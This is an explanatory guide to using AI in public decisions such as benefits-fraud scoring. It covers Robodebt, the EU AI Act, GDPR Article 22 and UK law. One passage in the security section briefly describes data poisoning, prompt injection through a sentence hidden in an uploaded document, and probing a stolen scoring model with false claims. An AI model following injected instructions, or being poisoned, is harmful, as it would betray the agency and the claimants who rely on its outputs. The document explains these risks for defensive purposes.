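# Security, trust and human-rights safeguards for AI used in decision-making

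## What AI-supported decisions are and what can go wrong

Public bodies and the operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water works, use artificial intelligence (AI) to score, rank, summarise, recommend and sometimes act. An AI-supported decision is one in which the AI's output affects the outcome, whether or not a person signs it. This definition is deliberately broad, so it includes a caseworker's decision to refuse a claim after reading an AI-written summary of the file, even if the caseworker never saw a score and considers the refusal entirely their own.

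US federal law also defines AI broadly, as a machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" in pursuit of objectives that people define. American official documents now often call AI "super intelligence", or SI. Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which President Trump signed on 29 September, directs federal agencies to write "SI" instead of "AI" in their correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, by the law firm Wiley (2026), explains that the order does not change existing statutes or regulations, and that SI covers whatever the legal definition of AI already covered. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops voluntary AI standards, is updating its wording, but *Trump's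 superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported in December that some agencies still write "AI". The new term is easy to misread because AI developers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability, while an American agency's "SI" may be a simple statistical model that sorts forms.

### From data to decision

A fictional benefits agency helps people on low incomes pay their rent. It receives about a hundred thousand claims each year. Some are fraudulent, and its managers want AI to pick out the claims that deserve a closer look. They plan to buy the system from a software company.

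Deciding a claim would begin with data from the claim form, the tax office's earnings records, the claimant's history and any tip-offs from the public. A model that the software company has trained on old cases to recognise patterns associated with fraud would then give each new claim a score. A high score means that the claim resembles earlier frauds, but it is not evidence that this claimant has done anything wrong.

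A score affects a claim only once someone sets a threshold, the level above which the claim goes to a fraud officer. Setting the threshold is a policy choice, because a lower one catches more fraud but also pulls more honest people into an investigation. For each flagged claim, a second model writes a short summary of the file. No threshold applies to the summary, but it can omit evidence. If it leaves out a letter from the claimant's employer, for example, the officer may never look for it. The officer then pays the claim, asks for more documents or suspends payment, and that decision affects whether a household can pay its rent. The officers' findings also become training data for the next version of the scoring model. Since officers mostly investigate flagged claims, the agency learns little about the fraud that the model missed.

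Portugal's social security platform already works much like this. According to the OECD study *Unlocking the potential of trustworthy AI in social security*, it cross-references internal and external data, builds risk profiles of beneficiaries and companies, assigns each a risk level and proposes actions to staff.

Sometimes an AI system's output goes to a machine instead of a person. The US Department of Veterans Affairs lists a security product for "AI Behavioral Anomaly Detection w/ Automated Enforcement" among its more consequential AI uses. In a water works, such an output could close a valve before any operator reads it.

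### Rules, predictions, language and agents

Rule-based software applies conditions that people wrote down. For instance, a programme might work out child benefit from the number and ages of the children. Anyone with access to the rules can trace a result back to them, but the rules can still be bad. Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple automated arithmetic and raised unlawful debts against welfare recipients. Whether such software counts as AI depends on which law applies.

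A predictive model estimates something unknown from patterns in past cases, as the Portuguese platform does when it assigns a risk level. Nobody wrote these patterns down, so the result is harder to check. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank Brookings, contrasts AI systems with ordinary database queries. Administrators can follow a query's logic step by step if it gives an odd result, but when an AI system suggests denying someone a benefit, they may be unable to explain or even reproduce its reasoning.

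Language models generate text. South Korea's e-RFP system uses generative and other types of AI to draft requests for proposals and check them against procurement rules, and the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) reports a 70 per cent reduction in preparation time. An agent goes further by using other software to carry out a series of steps towards a goal. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) also describes an agent at South Korea's science ministry that searches social media and other sources for AI trends. The ministry shares the analysis with other agencies every morning. That task is fairly harmless, but if an agent had permission to change payment records, its mistakes would take effect without anyone having the chance to reject them.

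Real systems mix these types. The benefits agency would use rules to check eligibility, a predictive model to score the risk of fraud and a language model to summarise the file. Any of the three could harm a claimant.

### Who decides, who supplies and who is affected

A solely automated decision is one that an organisation takes without meaningful human involvement. An officer who approves every flag within seconds contributes little to the decision. Having too few staff can make a system's decisions solely automated even if its software doesn't change. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports this view from an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture, which is trying to do more AI work with fewer resources.

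Legal definitions vary and change over time. Under the Biden administration, US agencies had to give details of AI uses that "control or significantly influence" outcomes affecting rights or safety. The Trump administration narrowed the duty to "high-impact" uses, in which the output is "the principal basis" for an outcome. Brookings matched more than a thousand uses across the two years' lists and found 32 that had lost their special status, nine of them law-enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. For more than half of the 32, the agency said the output was not the principal basis for a decision. That may be accurate in each case, but a person whom the police investigate because of a score is affected whether the score was the main reason or one of several. This is a good reason to start from the wide definition and only then ask which legal category applies.

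The European Union's AI Act applies its main duties to "high-risk" systems, which are those used in certain sensitive areas, such as deciding who may receive essential public benefits or whether to reduce or reclaim them. The Act divides these duties between the provider, which develops and supplies a system, and the deployer, which uses it. In the fictional case, the software company is the provider and the agency is the deployer. Such a split is common. Brookings found that contractors had a part in 72 per cent of the fully deployed US federal AI uses for which agencies gave details. Neither the provider nor the deployer can judge the system alone, because the provider knows how the model works while the deployer knows the people it may hurt.

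An organisation that builds its own tools can hold both roles. Finland's social security institution, Kela, is in this position, and the OECD study of social security concludes that all of the Act's obligations are relevant to it. Kela's teams therefore have to reassess its role whenever they design or buy a system, and again when the data, underlying model or regulations change.

The affected person is the person the organisation makes the decision about. In the benefits case this is the claimant, who never logs in to the fraud system and may not know it exists. People writing project documents often confuse the affected person with the "user", which leads agencies to test a system only on their own staff. The decision also affects others, such as the claimant's children. Infrastructure decisions may have no single affected person. For example, a decision to stop a pump isn't about anyone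 in particular, but it can cut off water to a whole district.

### How widely governments use AI

The most detailed public count comes from the United States, where the president's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) collects lists of AI uses from federal agencies. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports that 56 agencies submitted 3,611 uses for 2025, up from 1,757 the year before. About half of the 2025 uses, 1,818, had reached a pilot or deployment. The growth rate is less certain than the 2025 total. Brookings puts the increase at 69 per cent, which implies a 2024 total of roughly 2,100, and attributes part of the rise to clearer reporting instructions.

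Agencies classed 445 of the uses as high-impact, which requires them to supply information about safeguards including testing, impact assessment, monitoring and appeals. More than 85 per cent of the high-impact uses already deployed lacked some of the required information. Agencies may have run tests without reporting them, but outsiders cannot tell whether they did.

Agencies use AI in more ways than the list shows. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are exempt, and other agencies may leave out national-security uses. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) also lets agencies report uses of common commercial products in consolidated form, on the grounds that listing every instance is no longer practical. The list may therefore have no separate entry for an official who uses an off-the-shelf assistant to summarise case files.

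In the OECD survey, 35 of the 36 participating member countries used AI in at least one area of government. Germany and the United States did not take part. The share using it for internal processes rose from 70 per cent in 2023 to 86 per cent in 2025, and the share using it for public services rose from 67 to 75 per cent. Only about a third used it for policymaking or for oversight. In 15 countries, generative AI already produced reports or summaries to inform decisions, which fits the definition of AI-supported decisions. Only 14 of the 36 countries required a risk assessment before deployment. The answers mostly describe 2023 and 2024, so use today is probably higher.

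*AI and the Public Sector* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2026), a paper for the campaign body Open Rights Group, counts over 1,500 public contracts for AI in Britain, with a reported value of £3.35 billion. *Over 70% of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI* (Castro, 2026) presents a Google-sponsored survey of 3,335 public servants in ten countries. Over 70 per cent used AI, and 18 per cent thought governments were using it effectively.

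None of these figures measures how many decisions involve AI. A translation tool and a model that scores every claimant in the country each count as one use, and a government with a single chatbot counts as an adopter. The figures show that AI has become ordinary in public administration, but the number of people whose benefits, visas or tax bills depend on it remains unknown.

### Security, trust and human rights

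A security problem arises when someone manipulates the system or steals from it. An attacker might tamper with the data a model learns from (data poisoning) or hide a sentence in an uploaded document that a language model then treats as an instruction (prompt injection). An attacker might also steal the incomes, addresses and family details that the benefits agency holds. A fraudster with a stolen copy of the agency's model could test false claims privately until one scored low.

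Officials and the public can trust an AI system more or less than it deserves. Officials may fall into automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. They may also stop reading the system's flags after a run of false alarms, and then miss the accurate ones. Mackenzie-Gray Scott cites survey findings that most people in Britain are uncomfortable with AI in decisions that affect their lives. Such discomfort is justified if the system is poor, so it would be a mistake to treat it as something for a publicity campaign to remove. The aim is calibrated reliance, which means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

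Human-rights problems can occur even when nobody attacks the system and staff judge its accuracy correctly. Five rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 come up repeatedly in benefits cases. Privacy is at stake when the agency combines records that people provided for other purposes. A model undermines equality if it treats some groups as more suspect than others, as happened to people with a second nationality in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The right to social security covers the benefit itself, so a wrongful suspension does harm even if the agency later pays the arrears. A fair hearing requires that claimants know the case against them and can answer it before someone impartial. An effective remedy requires a body with the power to correct the error soon enough to help the claimant.

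One fault can set off all of these problems. Suppose the agency's system accepts anonymous tip-offs through a web form. The model uses the number of tips about an address as an input, and nobody checks them. A landlord who wants to empty a building sends in dozens of false reports about the tenants, and their scores rise. This manipulation takes no technical skill. A fraud officer opens one of the files and treats the tip-offs and the high score as separate evidence, although the tip-offs caused the high score. The officer suspends the payments. The tenants receive a letter about "irregularities" and cannot rebut accusations that nobody has shown them, while their rent falls due. If most of them belong to one minority, the agency has also treated that minority worse than its neighbours. Some tenants give up and move away, and the agency closes their claims as fraud. Those cases go into the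 data for the next version of the model, which will then rate similar households as riskier even if nobody sends false reports about them.

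## Deciding whether to use AI for a decision

Before the benefits agency's managers compare products, they need to know whether the law allows the agency to handle claims this way, whether the model would predict what the law requires the agency to determine, whether a simpler method would be enough, what the consequences of each kind of error are, and how much the system should do without human involvement. It makes sense to take these questions in that order, since an agency without legal authority has no use for an accurate model.

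### Authority, target and need

A public body needs a legal basis for every step, not only for the final decision. For the benefits agency, the steps include obtaining tax records, matching them with claims, demanding documents and suspending payments. *A Trust Framework for Government Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Andrews, 2022) recommends that agencies be able to trace each automated decision to the legislation, regulation or policy that authorises it. This can be difficult because government software often mixes statutory rules with departmental policies that may conflict with them. Suppose the law on rent support lets the agency ask any claimant for documents, but suspend payment only on evidence that the particular claim is false. A fraud score could then help officers choose whose documents to check, but could not justify a suspension.

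Even where the agency has authority, the model may predict the wrong thing. The legal question is whether this claimant gave false information, but the model estimates how closely the claim resembles old claims that officers closed as fraud, not all of which were fraudulent. Managers can find such a mismatch by writing the legal question and the model's target as two full sentences and comparing them. If the sentences differ, a person has to find the missing evidence, and the plan must allow time for this.

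A plain rule may do much of what a model would do. For example, the agency could flag any claim in which the declared earnings differ from the tax office's figure by more than a set amount. It could also investigate a random sample of a thousand claims to learn how much of its losses come from fraud and how much from honest mistakes on a confusing form. Improving the form would cost less than building a model. Andrews wants governments to use rules for any decision that affects a person, or at least to test other systems against rules. The stronger reason to prefer rules is that claimants, officers and judges can read them. Andrews's reason is that rules give the same result for the same inputs and machine learning doesn't, which overstates the difference because a fixed scoring model normally returns the same score for the same data until someone retrains it.

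Missed fraud costs the agency money, but a false accusation can lead to a tenant losing their home, and that loss never appears in the agency's budget. A business case that includes only staff time and recovered payments will therefore favour automation, even if automation only shifts work and risk to claimants. Testing will later show how often each error occurs, but the agency can find out now how much harm each one causes by asking tenants' organisations and its own appeals staff.

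### From informing to deciding

An AI system can have four degrees of involvement in a decision. It may only inform, for instance by showing an officer that two income figures differ. It may recommend an action, such as investigating a case with a high score. It may decide subject to review, for instance by drafting a suspension that takes effect once an officer approves it, or it may decide alone.

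The agency can automate some outcomes more than others. It could let software approve straightforward claims on its own but require an officer to make every refusal, because a wrong approval costs some money and a wrong refusal may lead to an eviction.

Software can in effect decide alone even when a person is involved in the process. In *We said 'never again' after Robodebt* (The New Daily, 2026), the independent Australian MP Kate Chaney describes one such case, an aged-care program in which a human assessor enters the details but cannot change the support package that the software calculates. She also objects that a reviewer can only order a new assessment, after which the software calculates the package again. Chaney contrasts this with the automatic calculation of rebates after a visit to the doctor, which few people mind. A rebate follows from a few fixed facts, and an error is small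 and easy to correct, whereas a care package depends on a judgement about what an elderly person needs.

### Robodebt

Australian officials had compared welfare recipients' declared earnings with tax records for years before Robodebt. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces the overview in which the Royal Commission into the scheme describes this older practice. Each year officers reviewed about 20,000 files with large discrepancies and strong signs of overpayment. They contacted the recipient and, if necessary, required the employer to provide details of individual payments. A discrepancy was a reason to review a file but did not by itself prove an overpayment.

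In 2015 the government decided to pursue 866,857 discrepancies from three earlier financial years, mostly online and with as little staff involvement as possible. It expected the wider package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Recipients now had to explain the discrepancy themselves. If they didn't, the system calculated a debt from the tax figure.

*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021), the Federal Court judgment that approved the first settlement with victims, explains the calculation. The tax office knew how much an employer had paid someone over a period longer than a fortnight, often a year. The system divided this total evenly among the fortnights in the period and compared the result with the income the person had reported for each one. If the averaged income was high enough to reduce the benefit, the system treated the difference as an overpayment.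 The law, however, based each fortnight's benefit on the income of that fortnight.

Deanna Amato, who later brought a test case against the government, had worked full-time for the first half of a financial year and then stopped to study on a student allowance. In an invented example with the same pattern, a student earns A$1,500 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, leaves the job, and then receives an allowance of A$500 a fortnight for 13 fortnights with no earnings. The allowance falls by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income above A$400. The student has reported everything correctly and owes nothing, but the employer has given the whole financial year as the period of work.

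| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings for the year | 13 × A$1,500 | A$19,500 |
| Averaged fortnightly income | A$19,500 ÷ 26 | A$750 |
| Supposed overpayment per fortnight | (A$750 − A$400) × 0.5 | A$175 |
| False debt | 13 × A$175 | A$2,275 |

With the 10 per cent penalty that the department could add, the student would face a demand for A$2,502.50.

Uneven incomes were common. Peter Whiteford, a social policy scholar at the Australian National University, analysed the government's own data for the Royal Commission, and the tax policy site Austaxpolicy published a summary. Among people with earnings, less than 3 per cent of those on youth payments had a stable income throughout a financial year, compared with around 5 per cent of those on the main unemployment payment and 5 to 10 per cent of those on parenting payments. Checking a few hundred real cases by hand before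 the launch would have revealed the problem.

The scheme also made the error hard to correct. Its designers left the compliance team's telephone number out of the letters so that people would have to respond online. Recipients had to account for earnings from as long as five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. In the 2015 pilots only about 40 per cent of recipients made contact, so the planners had good reason to expect that most people would end up with an averaged debt. By late January 2017, 76 per cent of those in the online scheme had one. Whiteford (2021), in *Debt by design*, argues that the fault therefore lay in the policy itself, not its implementation. Although the law required the government to prove a debt, Robodebt shifted that burden to individuals.

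Between July 2015 and November 2019 the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The Conversation's *Robodebt not only broke the laws of the land* estimates that about 80 per cent of the debts calculated by averaging were false, by dividing the 470,000 debts the government conceded by a total of roughly 567,000. But when officials later recalculated debts from payslips, they found that some people did owe as much as the government had taken, or more. The estimate is therefore better evidence of how many debts lacked a lawful basis than of how many people owed nothing.

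The Royal Commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" and found that government lawyers had warned officials in late 2014, before it began, that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015, ministers received a memorandum stating that the plan would need new legislation. Within weeks, officials had drafted a Cabinet proposal that did not mention averaging, said that no legislation was necessary, and falsely stated that how income was assessed would not change. The Commission found that Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the legal position had reversed. Morrison rejected the findings against him. By the end of May 2017, an administrative tribunal had rejected averaging in about 29 decisions. The government neither followed nor appealed these decisions, and it conceded the point only in Amato's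 case, in November 2019.

The Australian government promised to refund what it had collected through Robodebt and paid a further A$112 million under the 2021 settlement. At the time, Murphy saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful. The Royal Commission later published thousands of documents, many of which the victims' lawyers had never seen, and these supported a claim that officials had known or hadn't cared. Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation. About 125,000 people have registered for a share, according to *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (Garbutt-Young). Most can choose between a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750 and an individual assessment. The settlement also covers people who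 became mentally ill after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt debt contributed to the death. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026, lists October 2026 to March 2027 for the fixed payments and mid-2028 for the first individually assessed ones.

The scheme had lost money even before the second settlement. In *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP*, Shorten quotes the Commission's estimate of a net cost of about A$565 million.

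Robodebt used no machine learning, although The Conversation's article calls it an AI system. The computer scientist Anton van den Hengel complains in *AI not to blame for Robodebt failures* (Bushell-Embling, 2023) that AI has been blamed for human decisions that automation magnified. He is right, and the case matters to anyone considering AI because better technology would not have given the government the legal authority it lacked. A machine-learning model trained on the scheme's debts might have predicted new ones very accurately, but every prediction would have rested on the same invalid calculation. The error would also have been harder to find in such a model than in the averaging, which anyone with a year's payslips could check on paper.

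### Should officials decide by prediction?

The benefits agency's plan relies on machine learning. In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan argue against using machine learning to predict individuals' futures and making decisions about them based on those predictions. They closely examined eight such uses, including pretrial prediction of reoffending, and concluded that the same objections applied to all eight.

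Wang and her co-authors dispute developers' usual promises of accuracy, efficiency and fairness. Developers predict what they can measure, such as arrests, instead of what they care about, such as crime. The people a system scores may differ from those in its training data. Many social outcomes are also hard to predict from any data. In 2020 the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported an experiment in which 160 teams used thousands of facts about American families to predict outcomes such as eviction and school grades. The best models did only slightly better than a simple model with four variables.

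An accurate prediction may still be a poor guide to action. An agency can know that a family will probably fall behind with its rent without knowing whether to send money, a debt adviser or nobody. The promised savings from using AI shrink once people get a real chance to contest decisions. Adjusting the model cannot remove differences between groups that come from unequal treatment outside it. People also change their behaviour when they learn what affects a score. Wang and her co-authors therefore want developers to bear the burden of showing that a system is not harmful.

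The usual reply is that the alternative to a model is an official, and officials are inconsistent. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), by Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag, found that Colombian asylum seekers in Miami had a 5 per cent chance of success before one judge and 88 per cent before another in the same building. People are also biased. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements with about 5,000 fictitious CVs, and those with white-sounding names received 50 per cent more calls from employers than those with Black-sounding names. Andrews makes a similar point about government, and doubts that involving a human reliably leads to an ethical outcome.

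The most direct evidence for prediction comes from bail. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) estimated that New York City courts could have jailed up to 42 per cent fewer defendants, with no increase in missed court dates, if they had followed an algorithm's predictions. This was a simulation, and the researchers had to infer how jailed defendants would have behaved if judges had released them. The result is still impressive, but it depends on the legal question itself being a prediction. New York law required judges to estimate whether a defendant would return to court, whereas benefits law requires officers to establish what a claimant earned and declared, which they can look up.

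The argument by Wang and her co-authors applies only partly to the fraud score, because the score concerns a hidden fact about a present claim, not someone's future. Their doubts about predicting the future count for less, but the objections about measurement, contestability and unequal treatment apply in full. These are good reasons to use the score to choose which files an officer reads and to keep it out of the decision on the claim.

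Even for that limited role, the agency has to show that the score is better than what its own officers could do with better training, a clear checklist and a colleague who rereads some of their cases. A faulty system can affect every claimant from its first day, whereas a prejudiced officer harms the people in one caseload. An agency that has never measured how often two officers disagree about the same file has no basis for saying that a model would be more consistent.

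### The written decision

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that new budget proposals state whether they need a change in the law, and that officials attach any legal advice on that point. It also wanted departments to record the basis for their assumptions about compliance measures, including the sources of the data. The Cabinet proposal of 2015 would have had trouble passing these tests. The benefits agency can meet them in a few pages, which a named senior official signs before the agency approaches any supplier. A defensible decision to proceed would contain the following:

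- The legal provision behind each step, with the complete legal advice attached, including any that is unfavourable. The Commission found it necessary to recommend that lawyers finalise draft advice within three months or record why they haven't.
- The legal question and the model's target, side by side, with the rule that an officer must find evidence in the file before suspending a payment.
- The results of the earnings rule and the random sample, and how much more fraud a model must find to justify its cost.
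- The cost of a missed fraud to the agency and of a wrongful suspension to a household, with the names of the tenants' groups that helped to estimate it.
- The degree of automation. The score may recommend claims for an officer to examine. The file summary may only inform, and the officer must read the original documents before any decision against the claimant.
- The assumptions behind the expected savings, with their sources, and the staff hours for investigations and appeals.
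- The permitted use, an expiry date and the findings that would stop the project. Mackenzie-Gray Scott proposes that agencies seek fresh authorisation before they put a system to a new use, and that approvals for systems with a high risk to human rights expire unless someone renews them.

On these terms, the agency can go on to the next stage without yet committing to use the system. If it decides against the project, it should still complete the same entries, recording which one failed and what would have to change. A manager who is later offered a new product can then check whether those changes have happened.

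## Finding out which laws and standards apply

Even when a law lets a benefits agency check claims for fraud, other rules govern how the agency may use AI to do it. The EU's AI Act classifies systems mainly by their purpose, data-protection law by how much a person contributes to the decision, and American federal policy by how much weight the output carries. The same fraud score can therefore be high-risk in one country and face few special rules in another.

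To apply these tests, lawyers need a short factual description of each component, not just a product name. It should state what the component is for, who supplies it, who uses it, what personal data it processes, what happens to a claimant after an output, and when the agency will first use it. The fraud score and the file summary need separate descriptions because the score ranks people, while the summary condenses documents. The fictional agency belongs to no particular country, so it can serve as a test case in each jurisdiction.

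### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act covers software that infers how to produce its outputs. Its recitals exclude systems that only execute rules people wrote, so the Act would not cover the agency's eligibility calculator. It probably would not have covered Robodebt's averaging either.

If the Act covers the software, the lawyers start with the ten practices banned by Article 5. Eight of the bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The other two, on AI that produces child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, have applied since 2 December 2026. Most of the ten bans have little to do with benefits work, but two are worth checking.

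The ban on social scoring covers rating people on their behaviour or personal characteristics and then treating them badly in an unrelated context, or out of proportion to what they did. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 give an example very close to the agency's plan. A welfare office that estimates fraud from a spouse's nationality or from behaviour on social media would break the ban, but it may look for fraud using lawfully collected data relevant to the benefit. A second ban covers predicting whether someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. Benefit fraud is a crime in many countries, so a model that scored claimants only on age, family type and neighbourhood would come close to breaking this ban. A model that compares declared earnings with tax records is further from it because it starts from facts about the claim.

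If no ban applies, the next step is to check Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. It covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. AI in products that already need outside safety checks, such as medical devices, is classed as high-risk separately, through Annex I.

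Benefits decisions come under the entry on public services, which includes evaluating who is eligible. A supplier cannot avoid the high-risk label through the Act's exception for detecting financial fraud, because that exception belongs to the neighbouring entry on credit scoring and does not cover public benefits. Nor can the supplier rely on Article 6(3), which exempts systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they only do preparatory work. That exemption never applies to systems that profile people, as fraud-scoring systems do.

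A more plausible argument is that the score only selects files and doesn't evaluate anyone's eligibility. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the Commission has published draft guidelines on classification. The final version may settle such cases. Until then, the agency should treat the score as high-risk, because it selects files to find out whether to reduce or stop a payment.

The case for treating the file summary as preparatory work is stronger, provided the summary only condenses documents. If it also rates how credible the claimant seems, it is profiling the claimant. A provider that relies on Article 6(3) must document its reasons before selling the system and register the system in an EU database. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, shortened the registration form but kept both duties. The agency can ask for the provider's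 documented reasons before signing a contract.

Once a system is high-risk, each organisation's duties follow from its role. The main ones are:

| Provider (the software company) | Deployer (the benefits agency) |
|---|---|
| Manage risks throughout the system's life | Follow the provider's instructions |
| Use relevant, representative training data | Make sure that input data under its control is relevant |
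| Write technical documentation and build in logging | Keep the logs for at least six months |
| Design the system so that people can oversee it | Assign trained staff with the authority to oversee it |
| Achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Monitor the system, report serious incidents and suspend use if it becomes dangerous |
| Assess conformity with the Act and register the system | Register its use, assess the effect on rights and tell affected people about the system |

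The agency can accidentally become a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. For example, if its staff instructed a general-purpose language model to recommend suspensions, and the developer never intended the model for benefits work, the agency would have the duties in both columns. Retraining the fraud model each year on officers' findings carries a similar risk, unless the provider planned for those changes and covered them in its original assessment.

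Annex III depends so heavily on purpose that similar software can be high-risk in one use and not in another. It has no entry for tax assessment, so a tax office could apply much the same statistical method as a high-risk system to tax returns without its own system being high-risk.

### Critical infrastructure

For critical infrastructure, Annex III covers only safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The Digital Omnibus redefined a safety component as one whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or whose failure would endanger them. Software that schedules pumps to save electricity has no safety function, but it would still qualify if a malfunction could leave a hospital without water.

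Two of the Act's protections for individuals do not apply to infrastructure systems, even high-risk ones. Article 27 requires public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before using a system, and Article 86 lets a person harmed by a decision obtain an explanation of the AI's role in it. Excluding infrastructure makes sense for a valve controller that processes no personal data, but less so for a system that chooses which districts lose power during a shortage, because the same poor neighbourhood can be cut off every time. Data-protection law may not help those residents either if the system has no data about identifiable people. The operator of such a system should carry out the rights assessment voluntarily.

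### Dates after the Digital Omnibus

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I. The amended Article 113 sets these dates for Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which contain Articles 6 to 27. The European Union said it postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Many compliance pages still give the old date, 2 August 2026.

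*Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments, calls "the AI Act was delayed" a misleading summary, because the bans and transparency rules were not postponed. The law firm COBALT also stresses that the transparency duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026. For example, if the benefits agency offers a chatbot, claimants must be able to tell that they are dealing with AI. According to the guide, organisations once had to ensure that staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures that support such understanding. Its claim that nothing already in force was rolled back is therefore too generous.

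The right to an explanation in Article 86 is outside the postponed sections, so it has formally applied since August 2026. But it concerns decisions that use high-risk systems, and Article 6, which defines those systems, does not apply to Annex III uses until December 2027. Claimants therefore probably cannot rely on the right yet, though a cautious agency would give explanations anyway.

If the first unit of a given type and model is lawfully on the market before the new duties start, the duties apply to that unit and later units of the same design only after a significant design change. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed. A supplier therefore has a reason to launch before December 2027. The agency has little reason to help, because it would be using an unassessed system on claimants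 for up to two years and eight months longer than the Act otherwise allows.

### When a score is itself a decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, and it applies whatever class the AI Act assigns to a system. Its Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, gives the refusal of a social benefit as an example of a legal effect. Adding a human reviewer takes a decision outside Article 22 only if the review is meaningful. European data-protection authorities read the article as a ban that applies even if nobody objects, though Rijo notes that the Commission later tried to change this reading.

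A solely automated decision is lawful if it is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. A benefits agency realistically needs a law authorising such decisions, since someone who depends on the money for rent is hardly free to refuse consent. That law must also protect claimants' rights and interests. Stricter conditions apply to health data, which a rent-support file may well contain.

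In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, the company gave only a general outline, citing trade secrecy. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. But the Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

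Treating the score as the decision closes a gap in protection that worried the Court. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant could demand an explanation only from the lender, which did not know how the score worked. The company that did know would have no duties under Article 22.

The ruling concerned a private contract and two separate organisations, so it does not automatically cover a score that a public agency uses internally. But if officers suspend nearly every claim above the threshold, a court could apply the same reasoning and find that the software in effect made the decisions and the officers only signed them. A high rate of agreement does not prove this on its own, because officers would also tend to agree with an accurate score. The case files are better evidence, because they show what each suspension was based on. If it was a document that the officer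 found and the claimant could answer, the officer used the score only to decide where to look. Article 22 probably applies if the officer's notes merely repeat the score.

The score may also affect claimants before an officer reaches a conclusion. Suppose the agency holds back rent payments for every flagged claimant until an officer is free, and the queue is six weeks long. The software alone has then caused a delay that could lead to someone losing their home. The agency can avoid this by continuing to pay while it checks.

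### The United Kingdom's two routes

On 5 February 2026, Britain replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which generally allow organisations to take significant decisions by solely automated means if they provide safeguards. They must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, remain under tighter restrictions. A British benefits agency could therefore automate the suspension of benefits more easily than a German one, at least when the decision does not use data about the claimant's disability.

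These safeguards apply only to decisions made without meaningful human involvement. If an officer reads the file, takes the score into account and suspends the payment, Article 22C does not cover the decision, even if the officer would not have suspended the payment without the score. The claimant can still use ordinary appeal rights and challenge the decision under public law.

Huq (2026) argues in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that a much older rule helps fill this gap. In the 1970s case *Tameside*, a newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, but the education secretary ordered it to continue with a plan to replace them. He thought the council had too little time to select pupils, especially as teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The House of Lords ruled against him. Lord Diplock's test was whether the education secretary had asked the right question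 and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. He knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could manage without their help.

Huq would apply the same duty to an official who relies on AI. A reasonable inquiry would cover the claimant's circumstances and whether the system is suitable and reliable. How far it must go would depend on the statute and on how much the official relies on the output. At the agency, someone would need to know how well the model performs on claims like the one being decided, such as those from people with irregular earnings.

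The weakness of this route is that later cases leave the choice of inquiries largely to the public body. A judge intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information, even if more checks would have been sensible. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is strict enough for AI and suggests closer review where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the present standard is adequate, because information about a system's reliability becomes central once an official depends on that system.

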